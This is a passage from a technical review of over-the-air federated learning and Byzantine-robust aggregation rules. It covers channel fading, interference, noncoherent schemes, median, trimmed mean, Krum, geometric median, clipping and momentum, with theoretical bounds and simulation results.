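As in FedPBC, this eventually gives every client equal influence. Each client needs to know its current $h_i$, but neither the clients nor the server needs to know the average gains $\Lambda$ or the type of fading.

With normalisation, the noise that the server adds to the model grows with $B_t$. A client that has been silent for ten rounds may return with an update ten times as large as the others, which alone would make the noise power in that round 100 times higher.

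For smooth losses that need not be convex, the average squared gradient falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The contribution of receiver noise is of the order

$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{c^2\gamma^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{E}{nT}}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability with which any client is active. A smaller $\gamma$ brings $c$ closer to 1 but raises $1/\gamma^2$, so the bound contains the same trade-off as before. The proof also assumes that a client's channel in one round is independent of its channel in the next, which may fail for a phone that stays behind the same wall. And the $1/\sqrt{T}$ guarantee applies only to very long runs. With the 30 clients and ten local steps of the paper's experiment, the stated condition requires more than 100 billion rounds. The experiment had 800.

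That experiment simulated clients scattered over a cell 1,500 metres in radius, learning to recognise handwritten digits from very uneven data. The average gain of a client at the edge was 47 times weaker than that of a client at 500 metres. FedOAG reached about 83% accuracy whether clients stood still or moved at up to 9 km/h. The best competing method, which accepts some bias to reduce noise and needs to know the average gains, reached 81% when clients stood still and below 80% when they moved. Forcing every client to transmit gave unstable results.

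The experiment tested only mild movement, since each client stayed within 50 metres of its starting point. For a client 1,000 metres away, that changes the average gain by about a fifth at most. The researchers chose $\gamma$ by trying several values, and accuracy peaked at an intermediate one. They have no rule for setting it without knowing the average gains.

### CHARGE-FL: clients that have done different amounts of work

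FedOAG lets clients miss a transmission but assumes that they all finish their local steps. *Channel-Adaptive Robust Aggregation for Over-the-Air Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Networks* (Fatima, Shaban and colleagues, July 2026) proposes CHARGE-FL, which addresses stragglers. The server can request updates early, for example when channels are good, and groups clients by the number of local steps they have completed.

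In the first version, each group transmits in its own slot and uses COTAF's scaling with the longest expected update in that group. This lets clients that have taken few steps, and so have short updates, amplify them more. The server averages within each group and then across groups. A round can need up to $E$ transmissions instead of one. The second version replaces the groups' scaling factors with their average, so each client transmits only once.

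Fatima and colleagues prove a $1/T$ rate for strongly convex losses and describe the average as unbiased because its weights add up to 1. But each group gets equal weight, regardless of how many clients it has. If 29 clients finish ten steps and one finishes a single step, that straggler gets half the total weight. Because it is alone in its group, the noise in its slot isn't averaged out either. In the simulations, accuracy fell slightly when 20% of clients were stragglers, a related effect that they attribute to small groups.

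The second version has two further problems. If everyone transmits together, the server receives a single sum and can no longer weight the groups separately, yet the paper's equation still has one received signal per group. The averaged scaling factor can make clients exceed the power limit. If one group's updates are ten times as long as another's, averaging the two groups' factors would make the clients with long updates transmit at about 50 times the permitted power.

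The experiments used 30 clients, 150 rounds and a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, with CIFAR-10 and the similar but harder CIFAR-100. CHARGE-FL did better than COTAF as the share of stragglers grew, and it took about 30% less time. At $-5$ dB, the second version of CHARGE-FL lost accuracy but still converged, while COTAF failed. The paper shows this only as curves and doesn't state final accuracies.

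COTAF's failure is surprising, since Sery and colleagues had used it to train on CIFAR-10 at $-4$ dB with only ten clients. The two simulations may define SNR differently. Fatima and colleagues also excluded stragglers from COTAF, which left it with less data and fewer clients to average out the noise. If their simulation followed the printed formula, CHARGE-FL also had extra transmit power.

### Bursts of interference

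The analysis so far assumes noise with a finite variance $\sigma^2$. Interference can come in bursts, from a nearby transmitter or a switching motor, and a burst that hits a summed signal corrupts every device's contribution at once. Researchers model these bursts with heavy-tailed noise, in which the probability of a value larger than $x$ falls only as $x^{-\alpha}$. If the tail index $\alpha$ is below 2, the variance is infinite, and bounds that contain $\sigma^2$ no longer apply.

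Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Over the Air*, derived how much this slows training. Their bound for non-convex losses shrinks as

$$\frac{\ln T}{T^{\,1-1/\alpha}}$$

Ignoring the logarithm, a tenfold improvement takes about 130 times as many rounds at $\alpha = 1.9$, 1,000 times as many at 1.5 and 100 billion times as many at 1.1. These figures are upper limits, but simulations show the same trend. In *Edge Intelligence Over the Air* (2023), lowering $\alpha$ from 1.9 to 1.1 slowed convergence by orders of magnitude when 100 devices learned to recognise handwritten digits.

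Wang and colleagues' bound applies to a version of AdaGrad, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its past gradients. An enormous received value also enlarges the divisor, so it can't move the model arbitrarily far, but it makes later steps smaller. The server can also clip the values it receives. *Federated learning with heavy-tailed gradient noise and communication noise* (2026) cites median anchored clipping, a method designed for over-the-air training. Clipping works best when genuine values are predictable, because a limit that is too low also cuts off genuine updates.

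### When the waves do not line up

Channel inversion also has to correct the phase. A client whose wave arrives 60 degrees out of step contributes only half its update, and at 180 degrees its update is subtracted. At 2.4 GHz, the frequency in the FedOAG simulation, moving a phone six centimetres further from the server reverses the sign. Clients therefore need accurate shared timing and a fresh channel estimate.

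Chen and Bozorgasl (2026), in *Resource-Element Energy Difference for Noncoherent Over-the-Air Federated Learning*, avoid phases altogether. Their method, REED, measures only the energy of the received signal. Energy is never negative, so each parameter needs two slots (or two frequencies), one for positive values and one for negative ones. A client that wants to send 0.3 transmits with energy proportional to 0.3 in the positive slot and stays silent in the negative one. It picks a random phase and corrects only for its average channel gain. The server subtracts the energy in the second slot from the energy in the first:

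$$\hat s = \frac{|y_+|^2 - |y_-|^2}{g}$$

where $g$ is the amplification. This estimate of the sum is correct on average, but its variance under Rayleigh fading is

$$S_+^2 + S_-^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{g}(S_+ + S_-) + \frac{2\sigma^4}{g^2}$$

where $S_+$ is the sum of all the positive values and $S_-$ the sum of the sizes of all the negative ones. More transmit power shrinks the last two terms and leaves the first two unchanged. If ten clients all send 1, the estimate of their average has a standard deviation of at least 1, as large as the average itself. With 100 clients it would still be 1. Only repetition helps, and using $M$ independently fading pairs of slots divides the first two terms by $M$.

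Training can tolerate this because the error shrinks with the updates, as it does in COTAF, and Chen and Bozorgasl proved the usual $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate. They simulated ten clients at $-10$ dB. After 100 rounds, the accuracies on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) were:

| Task and data split | No noise | Phases aligned | REED, 1 pair | REED, 2 pairs | REED, 4 pairs |
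|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.6% | not tested | not tested |
| MNIST, uneven | 93.2% | 93.2% | 92.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Fashion-MNIST, even | 75.0% | 75.1% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, uneven | 72.8% | 73.1% | 69.7% | 72.3% | 72.6% |

Two pairs recovered most of the loss on uneven data, but they took four slots per parameter and twice the energy. Good classifiers exceed 90% on Fashion-MNIST, so these models were far from fully trained, and the results do not show whether REED keeps up later in training.

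Amplifiers cause another problem because they distort signals above a certain peak, whereas theory usually limits only the average power. Most entries of an update are close to zero and a few are large, so the peak can be very high. *AirGC-CD* (Jang, Lyu and Yang, 2026) cites measurements in which the peak power was more than 1,000 times the average. A client can scale down the whole signal until the peak fits, which loses the small values in noise, or clip the peaks, which biases the sum. AirGC-CD first mixes the parameters with a random matrix that all clients share, so that the transmitted values follow a bell curve whatever the update looks like. Clipping then multiplies the signal by a known factor on average (0.68 if the limit is one standard deviation). The receiver can undo this, which leaves an error with mean zero.

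Many designs also need side information, such as the mean and variance of each client's gradient, and assume it arrives without errors. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Sensing-Native Over-the-Air Federated Learning* that errors in these few numbers amplify the error in the whole sum.

### Why a sum is hard to defend

Defences against Byzantine clients usually compare individual updates and limit the influence of outliers. Over-the-air aggregation prevents this comparison because the server receives only the sum of the updates. In the earlier example with nine clients sending 1 and one sending 1,000, the server receives 1,009 and cannot determine whether one client or all ten caused the high total. It also cannot use the median to limit the outlier's influence, because it has only one number.

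An attacker's transmit power limits the damage it can do, but one attacker can still outweigh several honest clients. Channel inversion makes honest clients reduce their power to suit the weakest channel, and an attacker can ignore this. If the attacker's channel is ten times as strong as the weakest, its signal can arrive ten times as strong as any honest client's. A value of $-10$ against nine values of 1 makes the average negative. Sifaou and Li (2022), in *Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, mention an earlier defence in which all clients transmit at full power. This removes the attacker's power advantage but gives more weight to clients with good channels.

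Sifaou and Li's own method, ROTAF, lets the server make some comparisons again by collecting several averages per round. The server randomly divides the clients into $G$ groups in each round and gives each group its own time slot. It then takes the geometric median of the $G$ noisy group averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. One bad client can corrupt its whole group's average, so the guarantee requires fewer than $G/2$ bad clients. With 100 clients in 20 groups, the method tolerates up to nine bad clients, whereas separate transmissions would allow up to 49. Ten bad clients would all land in different groups in about one round in ten, corrupting half the averages. More groups give more protection but take more time, and putting each client in its own group removes the benefit of transmitting together.

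Uneven data reduced accuracy more than the attacks did. In simulations with $G = 20$ groups and no attack, ROTAF's accuracy on handwritten digits was 95.3% with evenly distributed data and 65.6% with uneven data. Sifaou and Li addressed this by resampling: the server replaces the group averages with averages of $s$ randomly chosen groups before it takes the median. With $s = 3$, accuracy rose to 93.8%. But a bad group now contaminates several of the new averages, so the guarantee holds only when the number of bad clients $f$ is below $G/(2s)$, which allows three. The experiments with five attackers fall outside this guarantee. Their accuracy was 95.5%, higher than without an attack, so the attack cannot have been very damaging. The theory also requires strongly convex losses and perfect knowledge of the channels.

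Another approach computes the geometric median over the air. The standard procedure, the Weiszfeld algorithm, repeatedly takes a weighted average in which updates far from the current estimate count for less. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation*, noted that the channel can also add these weighted updates. This method needs several transmissions per round. It also seems vulnerable, because the server cannot see individual updates and must rely on clients to apply their own weights, which a Byzantine client can refuse to do.

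Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose FedSAC in *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture*. The method keeps a reputation for each device based on past rounds and uses these reputations to group the devices, aiming to shield at least some of them from attackers.

In sign voting, each client sends only "up" or "down" for each parameter, and the server follows the majority. An update of 1,000 then counts no more than an update of 1, provided that an attacker cannot send its vote with a stronger signal. But ignoring size can also move a parameter in the opposite direction from the average. If six clients compute updates of $-0.1$ and four compute updates of 1, the average is 0.34 but the majority votes "down". When clients' data differ, the vote can repeatedly overrule a minority whose data justify a large change.

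### Tests on real radios

Sign voting has some of the best hardware evidence. *A Demonstration of Over-the-Air Computation for Federated Edge Learning* (Sahin, 2022) tested it on low-cost software-defined radios. Devices voted by transmitting on one of two frequencies, and the server compared the energy on each, so the devices did not need to know their channels. Test accuracy exceeded 95% whether the data was distributed evenly or unevenly across devices. The experiment did not test voting as a defence against attackers.

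All the results above for COTAF, FedOAG, CHARGE-FL, REED and ROTAF come from simulations. Hardware tests of over-the-air training have been small. *Over-the-Air Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2021) used two sensors and a toy task. *Timely Parameter Updating in Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (2025) also used two clients, and reduced each gradient value to a single bit because of hardware limits. In *Energy and Spectrum Efficient Federated Learning via High-Precision Over-the-Air Computation* (2022), two devices transmitted together in a laboratory, and a cable supplied the shared timing that phones would have to establish by radio.

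## How do robust aggregation rules limit the harm from bad updates?

A server that receives each client's update separately, instead of only the sum, can replace the average with a robust aggregation rule. These rules limit how far a minority of clients can move the result, and most don't require clients to change how they train.

Six clients training a model with one parameter might send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50, where only the last value is faulty. The average of the first five is 1.04, but the average of all six is 9.2.

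### Five replacements for the average

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. The server sorts the values clients sent for it and keeps the middle one, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even. Here the result is 1.05, and it would still be 1.05 if the sixth client had sent 50 million. As long as bad clients are a minority, they can push the median towards one end of the honest values but not beyond it.

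The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It discards the $\hat f$ largest and $\hat f$ smallest values and averages the rest, where $\hat f$ is the number of bad clients the operator wants to allow for. With $\hat f = 1$, the server drops 0.9 and 50 and gets 1.075. If there are at most $\hat f$ bad clients, a bad value that survives the trimming does little harm because it lies between two honest values. The server discards $\hat f$ values on each side of it, and there are too few other bad clients to account for all the discarded values on either side. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proposed both rules for distributed training.

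Krum chooses one client's update and ignores the others. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its $n - \hat f - 2$ nearest neighbours, and it keeps the update with the lowest total:

$$\text{Krum} = \Delta_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{j\ \text{near}\ i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

With six clients and $\hat f = 1$, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. The total is 0.02 for 1.0, 0.03 for 1.1 and more than 7,000 for 50, so Krum returns 1.0. The server has to compare every pair of clients, which *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) describes as computationally expensive. The number of pairs rises from 15 with six clients to about 500,000 with 1,000 clients.

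Krum can also fail when few clients take part, even if most are honest. With five clients and $\hat f = 2$, each update has only one neighbour. Two bad clients that send identical updates then each have a total of zero, so Krum selects one of their updates. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the general point that having too few clients can make a round unsafe, as can having too many bad ones.

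The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^n \|v - \Delta_i\|$$

The ordinary average minimises the total squared distance to the updates, so an update pulls harder on the average the further away it is. The geometric median minimises the total distance without squaring it, so every update pulls equally hard, and an update of 50 has no more influence than one of 1.2. With one parameter, the geometric median is the same as the median, so any value between 1.0 and 1.1 is a solution. With more parameters, there is no formula for it, so robust federated averaging (RFA) approximates it with a few passes of the Weiszfeld algorithm.

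Centred clipping starts from a reference point $v$, usually the combined update from the previous round. The server shortens any difference from $v$ that is longer than a radius $R$, and then averages:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (\Delta_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{R}{\|\Delta_i - v\|}\right)$$

With a starting point of 1.0 and a radius of 0.5, clipping leaves the first five differences unchanged and shrinks the sixth from 49 to 0.5. The differences then add up to 0.7, so the result is $1 + 0.7/6 \approx 1.12$. Further steps approach 1.14. A bad starting point leaves a larger error: from 10, the first step only reaches 9.67, because clipping also shortens all five honest differences.

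### A common yardstick

Each rule came with its own definition of success until Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed one that covers most of them. A rule $A$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any updates and any set $S$ of $n - f$ clients,

$$\|A(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n) - \bar\Delta_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|\Delta_i - \bar\Delta_S\|^2$$

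where $\bar\Delta_S$ is the average over $S$. If $S$ is the honest group, the squared distance from the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the honest spread. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group that might be.

This requirement is strict because any client could be the faulty one. If 50 is the faulty value, the median is only 0.01 away from the honest average. But if 50 is the honest update of an unusual hospital and 0.9 is faulty, the honest average is 10.86 and the median is 9.81 too low. Its squared error is then a quarter of the honest spread, which is about the best any rule can guarantee when one of six clients is faulty.

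The proof of that limit also shows why no rule can tolerate half or more bad clients. Suppose $n - f$ clients send 0 and $f$ clients send 1. The clients that sent 0 could be the honest group, and their spread is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. If $f$ is at least $n/2$, there are also $n - f$ clients that sent 1 and could be the honest group, so the rule must also return exactly 1, which is impossible for any $\kappa$.

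With fewer bad clients, the same example gives a lower limit on $\kappa$. Let eight clients send 0 and two send 1, so the rule must return 0. The honest group might be the two that sent 1 and six of the others. Their average is 0.25 and their spread is 0.1875, so the squared error of 0.0625 is a third of the spread. In general,

$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

The coefficient matters because it carries over to the trained model. If clients send exact gradients with one step per round and $\eta = 1/L$, Allouah and colleagues proved that training finds a model with

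$$\|\nabla F(\hat w)\|^2 \le 4\kappa\zeta^2 + \frac{4L\,(F(w_0) - F^*)}{T}$$

where $\zeta^2$ limits how much the honest clients' gradients differ. More rounds shrink the second term but not the first.

The table gives the coefficients that have proofs, with values for 25 clients. Costs count the server's work per round, up to a constant.

| Rule | Server's work | $\kappa$ is at most | 1 bad client | 5 bad clients |
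|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $dn$ | $4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| Geometric median | $dn$ per pass | $4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| Trimmed mean | $dn\log n$ | $\frac{6f(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}$ | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| Krum | $dn^2$ | $(\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| Limit for any rule | | $\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.043 | 0.33 |

All these guarantees hold as long as fewer than half the clients are bad. Krum's guarantee applies to a modified version that counts one more neighbour, which fixes the failure with five clients.

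Only the trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks towards zero as bad clients become rarer, because one bad client can decide the result of the other rules when honest clients are evenly split. If twelve honest clients send $-1$ and twelve send 1, the honest average is 0, but one bad client that sends 1 moves both medians and Krum to 1.

Centred clipping is not in the table because its guarantee depends on the starting point. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, who proposed it, proved that it works if at most 10% of clients are bad. After $l$ steps, the expected squared error is at most

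$$3\,(9.7\,\delta)^l\,\|v_0-\bar\Delta\|^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2$$

where $v_0$ is the starting point, $\bar\Delta$ is the honest average and $\rho^2$ limits the expected squared distance between two honest updates. At $\delta = 0.05$, each step halves the first term. At $\delta = 0.1$, halving it takes 23 steps. The factor of 4,000 makes the second term too large to be of practical use, and the researchers note that they did not try to reduce it.

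Proven coefficients can also be far from the true ones. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define a rule's exact coefficient $\kappa^*$ as the largest ratio any set of updates can produce, and show that earlier bounds described as tight were loose. The table uses their improved bound for Krum. They also give the first robustness proof for Multi-Krum, which averages the $m$ updates with the lowest totals and which practitioners have long preferred. With 25 clients, five of them bad, and $m = 20$, its coefficient is between 1.3 and 4.4. Even this upper bound is loose when few clients are bad. With $f = 0$ and $m = n$, Multi-Krum is plain averaging and makes no error, but the formula still gives $\kappa = 1$.

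### How a minority can hide, and why momentum helps

Bad values within the normal range of honest updates are much harder to exclude than an extreme value like 50. Suppose 20 of 25 clients are honest and send values normally distributed around 0.1 with standard deviation 1. If the five bad clients all send $-1$, none of them looks suspicious, since about one honest client in seven sends a value that low. But the median falls to about $-0.2$, which moves the model in the wrong direction. Plain averaging would give $-0.12$, so the median does worse here.

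The five clients could not move the median any further by sending $-1{,}000$. A good rule limits the shift in each round to a fraction of the spread among honest updates, here about 0.3 standard deviations. But the shift does not cancel out over many rounds, as the noise in honest updates does.

Karimireddy and his co-authors proved that this weakness affects every rule that looks only at the current round. They considered algorithms whose result stays the same if the server shuffles the clients' names in each round, which includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median. For each such algorithm there is a simple convex problem on which the expected loss stays above the minimum by an amount of the order

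$$\frac{\delta V}{\mu}$$

no matter how long training lasts. $V$ is the variance of the stochastic gradients, and $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards.

Their remedy is momentum on the client. Instead of its latest gradient $g_t^i$, each client sends a running average of its gradients:

$$m_t^i = (1-\beta)\,g_t^i + \beta\,m_{t-1}^i$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this averages roughly the last ten gradients. In the example, the standard deviation of the honest updates falls from 1 to 0.23 if the model changes slowly. The five bad clients can then shift the median by only about 0.07, to 0.03, which is still in the right direction. If they keep sending $-1$, their updates are now almost five standard deviations from the honest average and easy to spot.

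If $n$ clients with identically distributed data each send one momentum vector per round, the average squared gradient shrinks as

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{T}\left(\frac1n + \delta\right)}$$

up to constants. With 25 clients, five of them bad, the term in brackets is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so training needs about six times as many rounds for the same result. Extra clients reduce $1/n$ but not $\delta$. This proof needs a rule whose error vanishes along with the fraction of bad clients. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) takes a similar approach with a looser requirement, which the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a variant of Krum satisfy for any $f < n/2$.

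Momentum works only if the same clients are bad throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that no algorithm can converge to the optimum if attackers can appear under different names each round, and they suggest registering participants in advance. Honest clients also have to return often enough to build up an average. Momentum therefore suits a group of hospitals but not a large phone network, where each phone takes part only a few times.

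To test the combination, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Five of the clients were bad, or eleven in one of the attacks. Momentum generally made all five rules faster and more accurate. Centred clipping did best in almost every case, even when 44% of clients were bad, far more than the 10% its proof covers. It also seemed insensitive to the radius, with good results at 0.1, 10 and 1,000. However, a radius of 1,000 probably clips hardly anything. If so, the rule amounted to plain averaging, and the attacks in those tests were not very damaging.

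### Seventeen clients, four of them bad

*Fixing by Mixing* compared four of the rules on MNIST. Seventeen clients, four of them bad, trained a small neural network for 800 rounds with a momentum of 0.9. The clients held very uneven shares of the ten digits. In the four attacks below, the bad clients either all shifted their updates slightly, staying within the spread of honest updates; sent a vector pointing against the honest average; reversed the sign of the gradient; or copied one honest client. In a fifth attack, they flipped labels. Each figure is the highest test accuracy during training, averaged over five runs. Without bad clients, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

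| Rule | Small shift | Against the average | Reversed sign | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 10.3% | 51.2% | 86.8% |
| Median | 68.7% | 19.5% | 28.0% | 64.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2% | 70.0% | 27.5% | 89.8% |
| Geometric median | 92.0% | 65.6% | 57.9% | 96.9% |

An operator cannot know which attack to expect, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. By that standard, only the geometric median helped much, and it still lost 40 points. Krum did no better than guessing under two of the attacks.

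The proven coefficients did not predict this order. With 17 clients, four of them bad, $\kappa$ is at most 8.3 for both medians, yet their worst results were 38 points apart. The trimmed mean has the best coefficient, 3.9, but failed when the bad clients sent updates with the sign reversed. A worst-case bound covers sets of updates that may never occur in training, and these bounds are not exact.

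The results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 17 points. The comparison did not include plain averaging under attack, so it doesn't show how much each rule improved on it. Averaging each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule kept all four rules at 70% or higher, which shows that much of the loss came from the uneven data.

### The price when nobody is malicious

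A well-protected system usually has to deal only with noise. If every client's update carries independent Gaussian noise, the median of many clients' updates has about 1.57 times the variance of their mean. A server that uses the median therefore needs about 157 clients to match the accuracy of averaging 100.

The other rules differ widely in how much variance they add. The trimmed mean has about 1.14 times the variance of the mean if it cuts a fifth of the values at each end. Krum keeps only one update, so in a model with many parameters its variance is close to that of a single client, which is 25 times the mean's if there are 25 clients. Multi-Krum avoids most of this increase by averaging 20 of the 25 updates. The geometric median has lower variance than the coordinate-wise median if the noise is equally strong in all directions. Its variance is then 1.27 times the mean's with two parameters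 and approaches the mean's as parameters are added. Centred clipping adds no variance if the radius is large enough to leave all honest updates unchanged, since one step then gives exactly the average.

Adding clients can offset extra variance, but not bias. If the updates are skewed, the median differs from the mean no matter how many clients take part. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a distribution with a long upper tail (density $3x^{-4}$ for $x \ge 1$), whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is 1.26. A server that takes the median would ignore the tail in every round, even though no client has done anything wrong.

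They showed the effect in training, too. They changed MNIST so that each digit was half as common as the one before, shuffled the images and divided them among 16 clients, so all clients had the same distribution and none was bad. Each gradient came from a single image. With the median, the geometric median and Krum, accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of the two most common digits. Most gradients in a round came from images of those two digits, so the rules treated gradients from the other eight as outliers. Accuracy did not stop at 75% with the trimmed mean or centred clipping.

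Batches of one image are an extreme case. The researchers accept that median-like rules may be good enough for ordinary image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly Gaussian. They are more worried about language tasks and unbalanced data, where heavy tails are common. Phone keyboard data combines the two, because each user types a few words often and many words rarely.

The price also depends on how many bad clients the operator allows for. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that a rule's worst-case error without any bad clients grows with the number it can tolerate. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extended this to any true number $f$ up to the assumed number $\hat f$:

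$$\kappa \ge \frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

With 25 clients, none of them bad, the limit is 0.04 if the operator allows for one bad client, 0.25 for five and 0.92 for twelve. Chen, Zhang and Huang also found a rule that stays within 84 times this limit, so the formula is a better guide to how the error grows than to how large it is.

Guessing $\hat f$ too low is worse than guessing too high, because the error then has no upper limit. If a second client in the six-number example also sends 50 instead of 1.2, the trimmed mean that cuts one value at each end returns 13.3. Chen, Zhang and Huang recommend overestimating by as little as possible. An operator who is unsure should still prefer the higher guess, since the harm it does is limited as long as $\hat f$ stays well below half.

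### Clipping that adapts to the updates

Norm-bounding did well in the simulations with very few hijacked phones, but no fixed limit suits all of training, because updates shrink as the model converges. Fixed clipping can also break a rule's guarantee. If all honest clients send nearly the same update of length 100 and the server clips updates to length 2, the result is at least 98 away from the honest average, even though the honest updates hardly differ.

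Adaptive robust clipping (ARC), the method of Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, sets the limit anew in each round. The server sorts the updates by length and shortens the $k$ longest to the length of the next one, where

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n} \right\rfloor$$

ARC then applies another rule, such as the median. With six clients and $f = 1$, $k$ is 1, so the update of 50 becomes 1.2. Sorting updates by length is quick, and the only setting is the number of bad clients, which most other rules also need. *ByzFL* (2025), an open-source library for testing robust federated learning, includes ARC, mixing, bucketing and fixed clipping.

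ARC also ensures that the combined update is never longer than the longest honest update. If fewer than half the clients are bad, $k$ is at least $f$, so the $k + 1$ longest updates include at least one honest update, and the clipping length is at most the length of that update. Under the other rules, the error is proportional to the spread of the honest updates, so the combined update can be longer than any honest one when honest clients disagree strongly.

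In the worst case, ARC makes the coefficient larger, from $\kappa$ to $\kappa + 2f/(n-2f)$, which is up to three times the original. The argument for using it is therefore mainly experimental. The 2024 version of the paper, *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with 17 clients, one of which was bad. The clients' data were uneven, and the server mixed neighbouring updates before applying each rule. These are the lowest accuracies across five attacks:

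| Rule | Uneven data, no clipping | Uneven data, ARC | Very uneven data, no clipping | Very uneven data, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Median | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |
| Average, no bad client | 76.5% | | 70.0% | |

With these numbers $k$ is again 1, so shortening a single update per round recovered between 16 and 49 points. It also made the choice of aggregation rule almost irrelevant. When clients' data were more alike and few clients were bad, ARC made little difference and did no harm.

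The paper argues that ARC preserves the benefit of a good starting model, in which gradients are moderate. In a test on MNIST, the researchers multiplied the starting parameters by up to five. ARC's advantage shrank and then disappeared at a factor of five, but at that factor training failed even without a bad client. They also proved that ARC's error can fall below the usual lower bound if the initial gradients are bounded. However, the theorem applies only when the fraction of bad clients is within about 0.2% of the breakdown point, so it probably does not explain the gains with one bad client in 17.

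All these methods rely on an honest majority because the server has no information except the updates. A server with its own trustworthy data doesn't need an honest majority. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BR-DRAG, a method in which the server uses a small, vetted dataset to compute a reference direction in each round. The server then turns each client's update towards that direction and rescales it. The correction grows with the angle between the update and the reference direction, so the server still uses part of an unusual update instead of discarding it. Xiao and colleagues report that, on handwritten characters and small photographs, BR-DRAG withstood high proportions of malicious clients better than the geometric median did.

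Suitable data is hard to get. A dataset that represents all clients may have to resemble their private records, and Chen, Zhang and Huang note that this raises the privacy concerns federated learning is meant to avoid. If the dataset leaves out a group of patients, it would turn that group's honest updates in the wrong direction.

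## Why do robust rules lose accuracy when clients' data differ?

Suppose five honest hospitals train a model with one parameter, and their updates are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The average is 4. The median and geometric median are both 0, and Krum returns one of the zeros. With these three rules, the two hospitals that sent 10 have no influence on the result. If they treat an unusual group of patients, that group's data has no effect on the shared model in any round.

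Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) measured the effect on handwritten digits (MNIST) in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. As in the test in the previous section, they made each digit about half as common as the one before, but they also sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the clients. None of the clients was bad. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy. The median reached 80.4%, roughly what a model scores if it recognises only the two or three most common digits.

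### Two explanations for the same updates

No rule can fully solve this problem, because an unusual client and a bad one can send the same updates. Let the first three hospitals have the loss $\frac12 w^2$ and the other two $\frac12(w-10)^2$. If all five are honest, their average loss is lowest at $w = 4$. But the last two might be Byzantine clients that only behave as if they had that loss, and then the honest clients' average loss is lowest at $w = 0$.

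The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any algorithm produces the same model. That model is at least 2 away from one of the two optima. For these losses, the length of the gradient equals the distance to the optimum, so the squared gradient is at least 4 in one of the cases. More rounds cannot lower this bound, and neither can client momentum, which does not remove the differences between clients.

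Karimireddy and colleagues proved the general version. Let $\zeta^2$ limit the average squared difference between the honest clients' gradients and their mean, as before. For every algorithm there are losses within that limit for which

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(\hat w)\|^2 \ge \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4}$$

In the example, $\delta$ is 0.4 and $\zeta^2$ is 24, so the formula gives 2.4, somewhat less than the true value of 4. The same paper proved that a suitable robust rule with client momentum reaches an error of the order

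$$\delta\zeta^2 + \sqrt{\frac{V}{T}\left(\frac1n+\delta\right)} + \frac1T$$

The last two terms vanish as training goes on. The first term has the same form as the lower bound, so only its constant can improve.

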